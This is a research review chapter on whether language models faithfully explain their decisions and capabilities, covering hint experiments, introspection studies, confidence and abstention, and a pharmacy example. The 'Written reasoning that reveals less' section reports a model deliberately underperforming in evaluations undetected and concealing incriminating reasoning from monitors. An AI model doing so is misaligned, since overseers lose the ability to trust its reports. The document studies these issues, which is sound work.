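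Young extended the experiment to 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included one. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. A model's maker and training method predicted this percentage better than its size did.

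These percentages are rough because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three automatic ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A simple keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the private reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would often not learn about the hint. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though final answers are usually shorter and leave out much else.

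*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look again at option B and find a sound argument that it would otherwise have missed. If that argument then led the model to choose B, an explanation that gave the argument but left out the hint would be incomplete but not invented.

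None of the hints concerned what the model could do, so we are extrapolating when we apply these results to reports of capability. The closest case is a hint that gives someone's opinion, which the 12 models acknowledged 53.9% of the time. If Ana remarks that a label looks like 5 mg and the robot adopts her reading, it might cite only the shape of the digits when it explains its answer. The pharmacy would then credit the robot with a success that was partly Ana's, and the robot's record would overstate what it can do alone.

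### Written reasoning that reveals less

Even incomplete reasoning can be useful to a monitor, a person or program that reads it for signs of trouble. Monitorability is how well the monitor can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed model card, which calls the change a "substantial decrease".

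The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. These tests show what the model's reasoning can conceal under that instruction, but they don't measure how often it conceals anything in everyday work. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

When told to, Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without the monitors noticing. A model may therefore misrepresent its ability on purpose, and its written reasoning won't necessarily reveal this. The tests didn't examine Astra's ordinary reasons for asking for help, so concluding that they are less faithful than Sol's would be an extrapolation.

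Future models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people couldn't read a model's reasoning at all.

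### Models that predict their own behaviour

If a model has information about its own processing that outsiders lack, it could in principle explain its decisions better than an outside observer could. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Looking Inward*. They asked models questions such as "If you received this prompt, what would the second character of your reply be?" and compared the predictions with the actual replies. The models had to predict without writing any reasoning first.

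Before training on the task, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, to test whether it could predict that behaviour equally well. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was more capable. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions followed the new behaviour.

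The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Models had difficulty predicting anything that depended on a long output, such as a story. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes a 2026 study in which models were no better at predicting their own temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) than at predicting that of other models.

Predicting an answer also differs from judging whether it will be right, as Ackerman's two games suggested. Binder and colleagues therefore provide evidence that models can have some information about their own behaviour, but only indirect evidence that models' reports of their own capabilities are accurate.

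### Planted internal states

A more direct method is to change something inside the model and see whether its report changes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments of this kind done at Anthropic in 2025. To find the internal pattern for a concept such as text in capital letters, Lindsey recorded the model's activity while it read such text and subtracted its activity on ordinary text. He then added the pattern to the model's processing during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

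When Lindsey planted a concept in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at the best layer and strength, the models detected and named it about 20% of the time, before they had written anything that could have given it away. He calls a report grounded if it would have been different had the internal state been different. This is the same idea as the changed-record test, applied inside the model. He stresses that the models still fail most of the time, and that they may have invented other details in their reports, such as how the thought felt.

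Another of his experiments shows that a grounded report can be false. He inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as though the model had said it. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he also planted the pattern for bread earlier in the model's processing, the model accepted the word as intentional. That report depended on the model's earlier internal state, as a grounded report should, but it was false because the model hadn't chosen the word.

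Singh and colleagues doubt that detecting a planted state shows self-monitoring, because the model may detect only that something is unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without interfering with its processing. Four models with public weights often reported an injected thought in this condition too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The researchers couldn't repeat the original experiment exactly, because outsiders can't manipulate the internal processing of the Claude models.

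These experiments planted concepts like bread, not beliefs about ability. If models report a strong artificial signal only one time in five, we shouldn't assume they can report the much subtler influences on a decision to ask for help. But this is also an extrapolation, and ordinary internal states may be easier to report than planted ones.

### What a model can put into words

A model might leave a factor out of its explanation because that factor was never available to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal representations that are available. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works in three steps:

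1. Take the model's internal activity at one layer, which is a long list of numbers.
2. Calculate how a small change in each number would affect the words the model writes now or later, averaged over a thousand varied prompts.
3. Use these averages to turn the activity into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say.

The averaging picks out what the model could talk about in general, not only what it is about to say. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In other examples, the lens showed the model had noticed a bug in some code or found a search result suspicious.

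Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models can report and reason with a small set of their representations, but can't report most of their processing. When the researchers suppressed this set, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning. This suggests that a model's stated reasons are more likely to be faithful for deliberate, step-by-step decisions than for quick, automatic ones.

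The lens is approximate, and its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word. Assuming that a model's estimate of its own chances belongs to the reportable set would be an extrapolation. If a decision to ask Ana depended on processing outside that set, the model could leave out the real cause even if it had no tendency to conceal it.

### Confidence as a cause of asking

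Two studies from Google DeepMind examine capability more directly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer a question. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model assigned to the answer it chose. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

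GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was about 77%, and its confidence predicted its choice about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty did. To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they raised it. The questions stayed the same, so the change in internal activity must have changed the choices.

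The internal pattern didn't reflect confidence alone, however. The researchers found it by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred answering over abstaining with questions where that preference was weak. Adding the pattern may therefore have pushed the model towards answering regardless of its confidence. A statistical analysis attributed about 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model used its confidence.

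In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it or already forms that judgement while answering. They took the model's internal activity from just after an answer it was unsure of and transplanted it to the same point after an answer it was sure of. The model then stated lower confidence in the second answer, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Its stated confidence therefore depended on a signal it had formed before anyone asked how confident it was.

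The studies make it plausible that "I asked because I wasn't sure" can be a faithful reason, but they don't establish it, because neither checked whether the signal that led a model to seek help also produced the reason it gave. They also used short questions, and the stated confidence came after an answer, so the results may not apply to confidence stated before a long task.

A model can also have useful internal information about whether its answer is correct but fail to express it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests in which stated confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones little better than chance, while simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. Such an agent could ask for help at the right times and still give Ana an uninformative percentage.

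### Training models to describe their own decisions

The changed-record test can also supply training data. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with hints, then removed the hints to see which answers changed. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing a hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

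| Model making the prediction | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Qwen's results | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own results | 83.4% |

The untrained model seldom predicted that a hint had made a difference. The gap between the two trained models suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining itself, though a comparison with only one other model can't show how large that advantage is. The trained copy was also explaining the original model, which the researchers left unchanged, rather than its own behaviour after training.

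Planted hints are a narrow kind of cause, so Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of edits to varied prompts, many of which came from real conversations. The models became better at predicting which edits would change their behaviour, including in the hint experiments, which they hadn't trained on. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and more mixed results. This is a drawback for Ana, who wants to be given a reason rather than have to think of yes-or-no questions herself.

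Tools that describe the model's internal activity didn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues gave another AI three such tools, and none helped it predict the effects of edits better than it could by reading the conversation alone. The tools' output often included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them.

Other projects train models to give narrower kinds of report. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) teaches small models to identify which of ten sentences contains a planted state. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to describe habits they have learned, but leaves open whether the models do so by introspection. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) changes internal states during training so that the model's reports come to depend on those states.

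#### Good choices with bad explanations

Accurate reports can also appear without training in reporting, but they may come much later than good choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character weighted five features, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The model saw only which product each character preferred, not the weights.

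The researchers estimated from the model's choices how much weight it gave each factor, then asked it in a separate conversation to state those weights. The table shows the correlations between the estimated and stated weights, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Stage of training | Choices match the characters' weights | Stated weights match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

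At the earlier stage, the model chose well but described poorly how it was choosing. Someone who judged its explanations by the quality of its choices would have trusted them far too much. Smaller models learned to choose about as well as the large one, but in the main comparison their explanations never became accurate.

A report can also match the choices by coincidence, so Atkinson and colleagues examined which parts of the model mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two sets overlapped more in models with accurate reports (0.34 versus 0.08 in the others), which suggests that the accurate reports came partly from the same process as the choices. A check like this might eventually identify unreliable explanations without anyone needing to know the correct explanation.

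The experiment concerned characters' preferences and did not directly test reports of capability, but a pharmacy could adapt it. The pharmacy could give a language model hundreds of invented cases in which the model's record, Ana's record and the penalty for interrupting her all vary. Under the asking rule, a rise of 0.1 in Ana's chance of success should count as much as a fall of 0.1 in the model's own, or as removing the 3-point penalty. The model's choices would show how much weight it gave each factor. If it gave its own record almost no weight, "you read these better than I do" would not be the reason it asked Ana, even when the statement was true.
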